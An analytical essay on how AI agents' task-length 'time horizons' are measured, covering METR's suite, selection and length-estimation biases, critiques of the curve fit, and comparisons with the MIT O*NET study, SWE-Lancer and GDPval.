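| Real work, half clean and half messy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 2 hours |
| Suite that is 90% clean at every length | 88% | 68% | 48% | 28% | about 3.5 hours |
| Suite with clean tasks at 15 minutes, an even mix at 1 hour, messy tasks from 4 hours | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | about 1.6 hours |
| Suite with messy tasks at 15 minutes, an even mix at 1 hour, clean tasks from 4 hours | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 4 hours |

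The horizons come from drawing a straight line between neighbouring points, with task length on a log scale. For real work, success falls from 60% at 1 hour to 40% at 4 hours, so the line crosses 50% at 2 hours, the midpoint on a log scale.

If 90% of a suite's tasks are clean at every length, every success rate rises by eight points. The curve keeps its slope, and the horizon, meaning the task length at which the agent reaches a given success rate, is 1.75 times its true value. If the long tasks are the messy ones, the curve is steeper. The 50% horizon falls from 2 hours to 1.6, but the 80% horizon rises from 15 minutes to about 24. If the long tasks are the clean ones, the curve is flatter and the 50% horizon is twice its true value.

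The messier tasks in METR's suite tend to be longer, which makes success fall more steeply with length. Whether it falls more steeply than in real work depends on how messy real tasks are at each length, which nobody has measured. If long real tasks are even messier than METR's, as the argument about fuzzy tasks implies, then METR's long tasks are too clean and its curve shows success falling too slowly with length.

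METR fits a formula that describes each agent with only two numbers, so results on very short tasks affect a horizon of many hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The researcher changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

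When the curve is steep, METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. An occasional failure on an easy task therefore flattens the whole fitted curve and moves its 50% point to a longer task length. As a result, a few unexpectedly hard short tasks can lengthen a strong agent's 50% horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

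Long tasks can also have a large influence. Leaving out the 34 public tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench tasks. On four of its eight-hour tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. The agent's goal in those tasks is to raise a numerical score, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can matter. If those eight-hour tasks had involved a different kind of work, Opus 4.6's reported horizon might have been several hours shorter.

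### Keeping the tasks that a model failed

Choosing tasks that a particular model failed would also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a developer has 100 four-hour tasks, and a model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time. The developer runs the model once on each task and keeps the roughly 50 it fails, which are the 40 it never solves and about 10 of the 20 it sometimes solves. When the same model tries those 50 tasks again, it solves about five. Its score has risen from 0% to 10% although the model has not changed.

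Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme are partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. Suppose another model with somewhat different strengths also solves 50 of the original 100 tasks, including 35 that the earlier model solved and 15 that it failed. On the filtered suite, the new model scores 30% and the old one 10%. The gap looks like large progress, even though the two models are equally good at four-hour tasks.

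The size of this effect depends on how often models fail at the same tasks. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models' unexpected successes and failures. At that correlation, if filtering made one model's success rate 30% lower than its horizon predicts, another model's would be about 11% lower on average (0.38 × 30). This estimate is rough because random variation between runs reduces the measured correlation, but it suggests that most of the handicap would fall on the model the developer used for filtering.

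Filtering affects a trend less if developers repeat it in the same way each time they extend the suite. They then test each generation of models on tasks that the previous ones failed, so every measured horizon is too short by about the same factor. A single round of filtering would shorten the measured horizons of older models more than those of newer ones and make progress look faster than it was.

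Regression to the mean also affects the recorded lengths of tasks, where it makes horizons too long. METR estimated in its March analysis that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of staff estimates are within a factor of four. Suppose that 40 tasks truly take 8 hours and 10 take 16, and that METR's recorded lengths are right half the time, half the true length a quarter of the time, and double it a quarter of the time. METR would then record 15 tasks as taking 16 hours, but 10 of those would really take 8, so an agent's results on "16-hour tasks" would mostly be results on 8-hour tasks.

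METR estimated the effect of errors in task lengths in two ways. Capping every recorded length at eight hours reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other method added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It suggested that correcting the error would shorten the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

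### What the slope of the curve means

The slope of the curve does not necessarily show how agents work through a task, though Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has interpreted it that way. In 2025 he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate would halve with every fixed increase in length. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord then concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

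*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the length–success curve can't support the conclusion that agents get steadier on long tasks, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every extra hour on half of all tasks, and with every extra 16 hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If 73% at one hour reflected a single constant failure rate, it would succeed on only 28% of four-hour tasks and less than 1% of 16-hour tasks. The agent seems to get steadier because almost all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind, but its failure rate is constant on each kind of task.

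Zhao proves that any curve with METR's formula and a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The illustrative β of 0.86 is in that range. The slope therefore partly reflects how much tasks of the same length differ. If METR replaced its tasks with more uniform ones, an agent's curve would probably become steeper, even if the new tasks were no harder on average.

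METR's tasks differ a lot in difficulty for reasons other than length. Fithian and a co-author found that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If length alone set the chance of success, this would happen about 60% of the time.

Zhao uses this agreement between attempts to separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of what Ord later concluded. In the larger 2026 data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that a rising failure rate could also mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

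The method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and selection could break that assumption. Zhao calculated the effect of keeping each task in the data with a probability equal to the agent's chance of failing it. The estimate, which should be 1 for a constant failure rate, was 1.14. When the probability was instead the agent's chance of success, the estimate was 1.73. Values above 1 normally indicate that the failure rate falls during a task, so selection alone could make it appear to fall.

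### Errors of level and errors of growth

If the choice of tasks always makes measured horizons wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. The table shows what happens when the factor changes over a period in which an agent's horizon on real work doubles twice.

| Tasks | Horizon at the start | Horizon at the end | Doublings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 |
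| Suite with horizons always twice too long | 2 hours | 8 hours | 2 |
| Suite whose error grows from twofold to fourfold | 2 hours | 16 hours | 3 |

If the error in the last row doubles while horizons on real work double twice, the suite will show three doublings. A real doubling time of 300 days would then appear as 200 days.

In Kwa and colleagues' forecast, a twofold error in level would delay the month-long horizon by 0.6 years, and a twofold error in doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. An error that grows as in the last row of the table would delay it by 2.4 years, because real horizons would double every 327 days instead of every 218.

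A change in the mix of tasks can add only a limited amount of false growth, though. In the clean-and-messy example, the horizon is 1 hour if every task is messy and 4 hours if every task is clean, so a suite that drifted from entirely messy to entirely clean would add two false doublings. METR's record from GPT-2 to o3 covers nearly 12 doublings. If two of them were false, the true doubling time would be about 250 days instead of the 207 that METR measured. A larger difference between clean and messy tasks would allow more false growth, but the drift would still have to continue for years to create most of the trend.

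Task choice could more easily distort the recent acceleration, because it covers fewer doublings. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If horizons on real work had kept doubling every 207 days between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the ratio of measured to real horizons would have had to grow nearly sevenfold to produce the 131-day figure. That is a lot for task choice alone, but a smaller drift could explain part of the speed-up.

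SWE-bench Verified is an example of a suite whose error seems to change with task length. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold (2.6 doublings) on METR's tasks and about 62-fold (six doublings) on SWE-bench Verified. Among 2024 models, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suspect that annotators caused much of the difference by underestimating the time for easy issues far more than for hard ones, which would shorten the weaker models' horizons and leave the stronger ones' about right. Growth would also look too fast on a suite whose tasks became cleaner with length, even if people estimated the lengths correctly.

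Kwa argues in METR's January note that an error of this type would hardly change METR's long-run doubling time, because the task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000. If the longest tasks were recorded at twice their true length and the error shrank gradually to zero for the shortest tasks, the range would grow by one doubling on top of about 13, or 8%. He also cites his colleague Tom Cunningham's caveat that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR's staff consistently overestimated or underestimated those lengths, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

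### Does the trend follow from the method?

Some critics go further and argue that METR's method would produce an exponential trend almost regardless of the data. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, claims that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from METR's assumption of a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The post reproduces the trend, which is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, using only each model's overall accuracy, the mix of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, without data on which tasks each model solved.

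The calculation works because METR spread its task lengths roughly evenly on a log scale. There are nearly 15 doublings between two seconds and 16 hours, so each doubling contains about 7% of the tasks. If a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, each extra 7 points of accuracy doubles the horizon. A steady gain of 12 points a year would then double the horizon about every seven months. One commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. The same results could look like a modest year's progress if reported as accuracy.

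The replies to the post make a good case that the logistic curve isn't responsible. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced it with a straight line and still found exponential growth, although the error bars became huge because some of the fits were poor. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of nearby length, without assuming any overall shape, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author said these checks had moved them towards thinking that the logistic fit doesn't matter.

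According to the METR employee, the trend comes from combining task lengths spread out on a log scale with raw scores that rise at a roughly steady rate. A different mix of lengths would mainly change the accuracy scores, which answers the objection that the suite's mix creates the exponential. Suppose four models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. On a suite with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 16 hours, they would score about 6, 13, 25 and 50%. Accuracy would then accelerate, but the horizons would still double from one model to the next. The horizon corrects for the mix of lengths as long as longer tasks are harder for models.

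METR doesn't use release dates to calculate a model's time horizon, so, as Fithian stresses, the exponential growth is an observation, not something the method guarantees. If new models had stopped solving additional tasks for a year, the chart would have gone flat. The growth also continues when the 66 SWAA questions, more than a third of the 2025 suite, are removed. On the remaining tasks, the doubling time was 172 days for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with 207 days for the full suite since 2019, a difference within the margin of error.

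The more serious form of the criticism is about how METR converts difficulty into hours. Fithian's statistical model gives each AI system an ability score based on its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. Ability therefore rose in a nearly straight line, and the exponential appears when METR translates ability into human time. That translation depends on how difficulty rises with length among the tasks in the suite, and Fithian sees no reason in advance to expect newly built, longer tasks to follow the same pattern. If METR's next 50-hour tasks were unusually easy for their length, horizons would jump without any unusual gain in ability.

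There is a theoretical reason to expect the horizon to grow exponentially, and it doesn't depend on how METR chose its tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task consists of many independent steps and one error ruins it. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate raises that to 138. If error rates fall by a constant proportion each year, as they tend to when developers keep multiplying the computing power used in training, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so the model is only a rough guide.

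The theory doesn't imply that the growth will continue, and the data can't show whether it will. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to Time Horizon 1.1. All four fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Which way the bias probably runs

METR's horizons are probably too long for most real software work. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, and the agents of 2025 did worse on messier tasks. Choosing tasks that models can't do would make the suite harder than real work of the same length, and the horizons too short. But this seems to have had less effect than choosing tasks that code can check and that need little context. The evidence that the horizons are too long is fairly strong, but estimates of the factor vary widely.

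The evidence on growth is much weaker and mixed. Kwa and colleagues believe that dropping failed baselines makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, which would mean models are improving faster than the trend suggests. Random error in the recorded lengths has the opposite effect. If the strongest models' horizons should be 30% shorter and the older ones are about right, METR has counted about half a doubling too many. That is small compared with the 12 doublings since GPT-2 but noticeable in a single year.

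A suite would also exaggerate growth if its tasks became cleaner than real work as they got longer, and the argument about fuzzy tasks gives a reason to expect this. In the only direct check, models made similar progress on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's tasks, but the check covers only models up to May 2025 and no task scoring above 8 for messiness. On current evidence, task choice is unlikely to have made the long-run doubling time wrong by a factor of two, but it could explain part of the acceleration since 2023. A better test would take its tasks from a list of what people do at work that was compiled without AI models in mind.

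## Length and success on tasks drawn from an occupational list

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech took tasks from O*NET and asked people in the relevant jobs to rate AI models' answers. The success rate fell by only 6 to 7 percentage points when tasks were ten times longer. By comparison, on METR's suite, an agent that succeeds on half the tasks of one length succeeds on about an eighth of those ten times longer.

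If the O*NET result holds, a time horizon is a poor summary of AI performance on most office work, and METR's steep curves may come partly from the tasks it chose. But the study differs from METR's at almost every step, and several of these differences would each flatten a curve on their own.

### From a task statement to a rating

The researchers started with 18,786 O*NET task statements and kept the 11,768 (63%) for which GPT-4 estimated that a text-only language model would save an average worker more than 10% of the time the task takes. This filter removed work like surgery and hands-on repair but kept tasks that are only partly text, such as a mechanic's written reports.

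A statement like "create project status presentations" is too vague to give to a model, so GPT-5 wrote six concrete scenarios for each statement, each at most about 150 words long. It then checked that each scenario needed only a written answer, contained all the necessary information, and covered a meaningful part of the O*NET task. After up to ten attempts per statement, 232 statements still had too few valid scenarios and were dropped, leaving 11,536 statements.

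In one scenario, a restaurant's till has broken down and a waiter has to write three bills for a party of five, with half-price starters, different taxes on food and alcohol, and a gift card. The study lists this task at five minutes. Another task, listed at one week, is to design a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, within a budget of $150,000.

The researchers gave the scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Every model got the same prompt and wrote one answer of up to 700 words, with no files or software to use.

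The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater chose a task from a list for their occupation and confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative. They then scored answers from five models, without the researchers telling them that AI had written the answers. The scale ran from 1 to 9 and described how a manager would see the work:

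| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful without substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after edits |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's, without edits |

A score of 7 or more counted as a success. Task length is the raters' estimate of how long a task would take, since nobody was timed doing the tasks. The median estimate was 2.75 hours. A tenth of the estimates were half an hour or less, and a tenth were 25 hours or more.

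### What changed between April and July

Mertens and colleagues released preliminary results in April 2026 and a much larger version in July.

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| O*NET tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Best models' success, spring 2024 | about 50% on 3- to 4-hour tasks | about 60% on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Best models' success, summer 2025 | about 65% on 3- to 4-hour tasks | over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks |
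| Fall in success when a task is ten times longer | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |

The April and July versions give success rates for different task lengths, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The researchers' July curve implies that the best models succeeded on about 56% of 3.5-hour tasks in spring 2024 and 68% in summer 2025. These figures are about six and three points higher than April's.

Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers in the July data were at least minimally sufficient. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69% covers only the written part of that work, since the filter had already removed the rest.

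### The slope compared with METR's

Mertens and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve like METR's, but a single one for all the models:

p = σ(a − b log₁₀ t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, and b is the drop in the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) when a task gets ten times longer. They estimated a = 1.02 and b = 0.27. At a success rate of 60%, the log-odds are 0.41. For a task ten times longer, the log-odds fall by 0.27 to 0.14, which is a success rate of 53%.

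A slope typical of METR's suite (β = 0.86) is b ≈ 2 on this scale, which gives a success rate of 12% at ten times the 50% horizon. Across the spread in METR's 80% horizons, that rate ranges from 9% to 14%. The table compares the O*NET curve with the curve for an agent with a ten-hour horizon and b ≈ 2.

| Task length | O*NET tasks, all models together | Agent with a ten-hour horizon and METR's slope |
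|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 88% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 12% |

The O*NET curve is so flat that a horizon is not a useful summary of it. The curve crosses 50% success at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds, which is far outside the data.

Doubling times also become hard to interpret. In the July estimate, horizons on O*NET tasks double every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's estimates, but much of that speed comes from the flat slope of success against task length. The best models gained about 0.41 in log-odds per year. With the slope estimated for those models (b = 0.31), that gain makes horizons about 22 times longer each year. On a curve as steep as METR's, the same gain would double the horizon only about every 17 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10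 percentage points a year.

They also re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got b = 1.08, four times their own value. That is about half the slope of METR's curves for single models, probably because they fitted one curve to all of METR's models. Comparing single-model curves would then show about a sevenfold difference in slope.

### Averaging over models and jobs

A curve that combines different models or jobs can be much flatter than any of the individual curves. For example, an agent might have a 12-minute horizon in job A and a 20-hour horizon in job B, with METR's typical slope in both. The last two columns show its overall success rate, first if tasks of every length come equally from both jobs, and then if job B's share rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as tasks get longer.

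| Task length | Job A | Job B | Equal mix | More of job B among longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 50% | 98% | 74% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 12% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 2% | 50% | 26% | 45% |

With an equal mix of the two jobs, success falls by 24 percentage points as task length rises from 2 to 20 hours. In either job alone, it falls by 38 points over a tenfold increase starting at that job's horizon. For success in the equal mix to fall by only about 6 points, the two horizons would have to differ by a factor of 10,000, such as 1.2 minutes and 200 hours. If the mix changes with task length, a hundredfold difference is enough to make the curve almost flat. The clean-and-messy example works the same way.

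In METR's data, success falls more gradually with task length when results are averaged over models. Kwa and colleagues plotted each task's success rate, averaged over all their models, against the logarithm of its length and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.07. Success falls by 16 percentage points for a tenfold increase in length if the line uses natural logarithms, or 23 if it uses base 2. Both drops are much smaller than a single model's fall from 50% to 12%, because the average combines models with horizons from two seconds to 110 minutes.

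Averaging over models doesn't seem to explain the O*NET result, though. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model and found that few were steeper than the combined one. Even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. Large models had a somewhat steeper curve than small ones (b = 0.32 and 0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

Averaging over jobs doesn't explain it either. The slope was clearly downward in 11 of the 22 job families, with b between 0.14 and 0.39, and indistinguishable from zero in the other 11. For computer and mathematical jobs, the family that includes METR's tasks, b was 0.29.

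The mix of jobs seems to make the overall curve steeper. Healthcare support tasks took 1.3 hours on average and models succeeded on 68% of them, while computer and mathematical tasks took 20 hours and models succeeded on 56%. The example had the opposite pattern, with the agent doing better at the job with longer tasks. When the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation, b fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

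But tasks within one occupation can also differ greatly. For example, a model might write a hotel manager a good staff notice but a useless shift schedule. If the longer tasks in an occupation are the kind that models do well, comparing tasks within occupations won't reveal that success falls more steeply with length for individual tasks. The researchers collected at most two scenarios for each O*NET task, too few to fit a curve for each.

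### Errors in the reported lengths

Errors in task lengths flatten a curve because some of the tasks recorded as taking 20 hours really take two. To simulate this, Mertens and colleagues started from a slope of 1.08 and added random errors to their task lengths. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. They consider errors of that size implausible, but accept that smaller ones may have flattened their curve somewhat.

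The simulation probably understates the problem because it seems to treat the reported lengths as true and add errors to them. The reports already contain errors, so true lengths must vary less than reported ones. If errors account for three-quarters of the variation in reported lengths on a log scale, they would cut the slope to a quarter of its true value. Given the spread of the reports, this would happen if reports were typically off by a factor of about 2.4.

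Errors nearly that large are quite possible. METR thinks 80% of its own staff's estimates are within a factor of four of the truth, which implies a typical error of about a factor of 2.1. If raters on Prolific were equally accurate, the true slope would be about 0.54, and a tenfold increase in length would lower the success rate by about 13 percentage points instead of 6.6.

Errors in the time estimates are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, 80% of the tasks would truly take between about one and seven hours, which is a narrow range for a list that includes both restaurant bills and leadership programmes. A slope as steep as those of METR's single-model curves would require an even narrower range. These calculations also assume that the errors are random. The curve would be flatter still if raters overestimated the time for work that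 looks complicated but is easy for a model.

### The pass mark and the people applying it

"Minimally sufficient" is a low bar, which might hide failures on long tasks. To check this, the researchers counted only scores of 9 as successes. The overall success rate fell to 27%, but the slope became slightly flatter (b = 0.21).

However, all three thresholds depend on the same raters. A waiter can check a bill line by line in a minute or two, but a training specialist who reads 700 words about a nine-month programme can judge only whether it sounds sensible, not whether it would work. If raters scored long tasks too generously as a result, the curve of success against task length would be too flat at every threshold.

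*Rising Tides*, a Substack post drafted with AI help, raises this possibility about the April version. It suggests that raters may have been tired or generous when they judged longer tasks. It also points out that Prolific sells data collection to AI developers, so raters may have guessed that they were grading AI. The post offers no data on either point, and raters who recognised AI writing could have become stricter or more lenient.

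Careless rating is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers discarded about 43% of the data they first gathered and collected it again, including all the ratings from people who failed more than one of four attention checks. People who failed one check produced the same slope as those who failed none (b = 0.27 for both). These checks don't rule out that attentive raters were too generous about work they could see only in outline.

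The Substack writer also doubts that a minimally sufficient legal brief saves much time if a lawyer has to check all of it. This objection affects what the 60% success rate means for automation more than it affects the slope.

### A written answer in place of the work

The written answer is the whole job in some scenarios, such as the restaurant bills, but only a small part of it in others. One scenario, based on the O*NET task of helping students with their coursework, describes a 30-minute video call with a student whose essay is due the next day. The model outlines how it would run the call instead of holding it, and the rater judges the outline.

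The method also makes answers to long and short tasks more alike than the tasks themselves. GPT-5 was told to write scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages or less, and models had to answer in 700 words. The study therefore excludes work that takes a week because it produces a large amount of finished material. Mertens and colleagues point out that a word limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. That would be true if raters expected a week's worth of output, but a rater who expects only a good summary has no reason to mark down a short answer to a long task.

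A model that gives a single answer also has few chances to go wrong. An agent on METR's suite may run dozens of commands, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of its work. A model writing a leadership programme can get one section wrong and still produce a document that a manager would accept.

Mertens and colleagues describe this difference with a simple model in which a fatal mistake in any of a task's N dependent steps ruins the result. The number of steps grows with length as

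N = N₀t^γ

where N₀ is a constant and γ sets how quickly longer tasks add dependent steps. The slope of the length–success curve is then b = γ/s, where s measures how much the number of steps a model can complete varies from attempt to attempt. If γ = 1 on METR's suite, a task ten times longer has ten times as many dependent steps. If s is the same for both sets of tasks, the O*NET slope implies γ ≈ 0.14, so a task ten times longer has only about 1.4 times as many.

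METR requires a long task to be one connected piece of work. The leadership programme task asks for selection criteria, a curriculum, a schedule, a measurement plan and a list of risks. These affect one another, but a team could draft most of them at the same time, so the week of work may be closer to several one-day tasks than to one connected task. Office work may really be like this, or the task may only look this way because it asks for a plan and leaves out the work of carrying it out.

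Mertens and colleagues consider the kind of task the most important explanation. They think METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, while labour-market tasks often have many acceptable answers and need a wider mix of knowledge. They ruled out the simpler explanation that METR's curves are steep because its suite includes questions that take seconds. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed the slope, from 1.08 to 0.99.

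The flat curve for computer and mathematical jobs suggests that subject matter isn't the main reason the two studies differ. Both include computing work, but METR's tasks require working software and the O*NET scenarios require text. One O*NET scenario, for a network administrator, requires a plan to train 25 staff in a new login system. If a model had to build and run that system, its success rate might fall as tasks get longer, much as it does on METR's suite.

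### Rising tides and crashing waves

The study's title refers to two ways automation could arrive. With a steep curve, each improvement in AI mostly affects tasks near the horizon, which quickly go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. With a flat curve, success rises by similar amounts on tasks of all lengths. "In a crashing wave scenario, a few people suddenly get knocked over," Mertens told Murray in *How will AI automation hit*. He said the water was instead "rising around everyone, step by step", which gives workers and governments time to prepare.

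METR's results and the O*NET results differ less than the wave metaphor suggests. At METR's typical slope, a task goes from 10% to 90% success while the time horizon doubles about 7.4 times. That takes 4.2 years at METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, and 2.6 years at the 131 days measured since 2023. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's surges as taking "just a few years", which is about right. At the pace measured on O*NET tasks, the same rise takes nearly 11 years. Both rises are gradual compared with a wave, but a worker planning a career could adjust far more easily to the 11-year one.

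Mertens and colleagues also project that by 2030, the best models will produce minimally sufficient answers to 88–97% of the tasks they studied. They treat this as an upper bound because it assumes recent progress continues, and they see several reasons it might slow down. They caution that their models received all the information they needed. In a real job, collecting that information can be difficult or expensive, so the projection is a poor guide to how much work companies will automate.

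### What this implies about selection for difficulty

A flat curve on tasks from an occupational list would be expected if METR's curves were too steep because it chose long tasks that models fail. But the selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. With the O*NET slope, a model that succeeds on 50% of tasks at one length would succeed on about 43% of tasks ten times longer, compared with 12% on METR's suite. If METR had 100 of the longer tasks, of which a model could always solve 43 and never solve 57, it would have to discard about 35 of the 43 to lower the success rate to 12%. Nothing in METR's account of how it builds and checks tasks suggests filtering on that scale.

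GPT-4 filtered the O*NET tasks, keeping those it predicted a language model could help with, and GPT-5 rewrote them as questions that a language model could answer. The raters therefore saw tasks chosen and worded for language models, although O*NET's original list wasn't compiled with AI in mind. The filter certainly raised the success rates. If language models are less likely to help with long tasks, it also flattened the curve of success against task length by removing a larger share of the long ones.

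The study shows that success doesn't have to fall steeply with length on every kind of task. But it can't show how much of METR's slope comes from METR's choice of tasks, because it also changed the format of the answers, the pass mark, the graders and the way length was measured. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change fewer things at a time, for example by giving models professional projects with real files to deliver and recording how many hours people had spent on the same work.

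## Length and success in paid projects and in everyday use

On freelance marketplaces, clients write a brief, supply the files and pay for the finished work. In 2025, OpenAI built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from priced software jobs on one of these marketplaces, Upwork. Models did not fail more often on the more expensive jobs, even though clients usually pay more for work that takes longer.

### Software jobs with a price

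SWE-Lancer has more than 1,400 jobs worth $1 million in total, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), and the best models at its release failed most of them. In the main coding part, an agent must fix a real issue in a company's software from a description, and tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa mentions this in METR's January note as a case where the time-horizon method doesn't apply. He thinks price should be a decent stand-in for the hours an engineer would need, and he doesn't know why it doesn't predict success.

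One possible reason is how companies chose which jobs to offer. The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter naterush looked at issues from Expensify, which makes expense-reporting software. Expensify's staff had discussed whether an issue suited outside contractors and was self-contained enough for a bounty. Issues that required knowing the company's code were therefore less likely to become jobs.

This kind of selection can hide an effect of length. Suppose a company has 100 small issues and 100 large ones, and the large ones usually depend on inside knowledge.

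| | Small issues | Large issues |
|---|---|---|
| Well contained | 80 issues, agent solves 60% | 10 issues, agent solves 50% |
| Dependent on inside knowledge | 20 issues, agent solves 20% | 90 issues, agent solves 10% |
| All issues | agent solves 52% | agent solves 14% |

Across all the company's issues, the success rate is 38 percentage points lower for large issues than for small ones. If the company offers only the well-contained issues to freelancers, the gap between small and large jobs is 10 points, and a benchmark built from those jobs will show almost no effect of length.

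The benchmark's set-up may also have flattened the curve of success against task length. Agents did not see the comments on issues, and in the three issues naterush sampled, those comments described how to build the solution. By naterush's count, 75% of issues had videos or screenshots, which the agents couldn't see either. An agent that fails because it can't see a screenshot will fail however long the fix takes.

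Price is also an imperfect measure of length. A client sets a bounty before anyone has done the work, and may offer more because the problem is urgent or because nobody has taken the job. Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes, and naterush's rests on a quick look at a few issues. Recorded hours would help to separate them. If success fell with hours but not with price, the reason would be that price is a poor measure of length.

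### Tasks that professionals took from their own work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's next benchmark of paid work, records task length in hours. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the five mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly computer-based if GPT-4o labelled at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

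Professionals in these occupations then wrote the tasks from their own past work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product an expert delivered, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation whatever its size, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Wang and colleagues count published tasks in 11 of the 23 O*NET job families, compared with two for SWE-Lancer.

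The rules leave out manual work and tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge, or communication with other people.

To score a model, experts from the same occupation compare its work with the human expert's, both unlabelled, and each comparison takes over an hour. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work at least as good. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok's work sometimes included the name Grok.

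The median published task took an expert five hours, and the longest took 100 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues give two different averages for these tasks, 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) and 9.5 hours, so the median is the safer figure. The experts reported their own times and reviewers corrected obvious errors, but nobody timed the work.

Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. This is evidence that length matters outside software suites like METR's. Because the win rate compares models with experts who did the same tasks, the decline means that models did worse relative to the experts on longer tasks. If long tasks were simply harder for everyone, the experts' work would get worse too, and the win rate could stay the same.

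This is weaker evidence than a curve from timed tasks, though. Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates separately by length, occupation and file type, so part of the decline may come from the kind of work, as in the MIT study.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. These models are more than a year old, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models perform or how steeply current models' win rates fall as tasks get longer.

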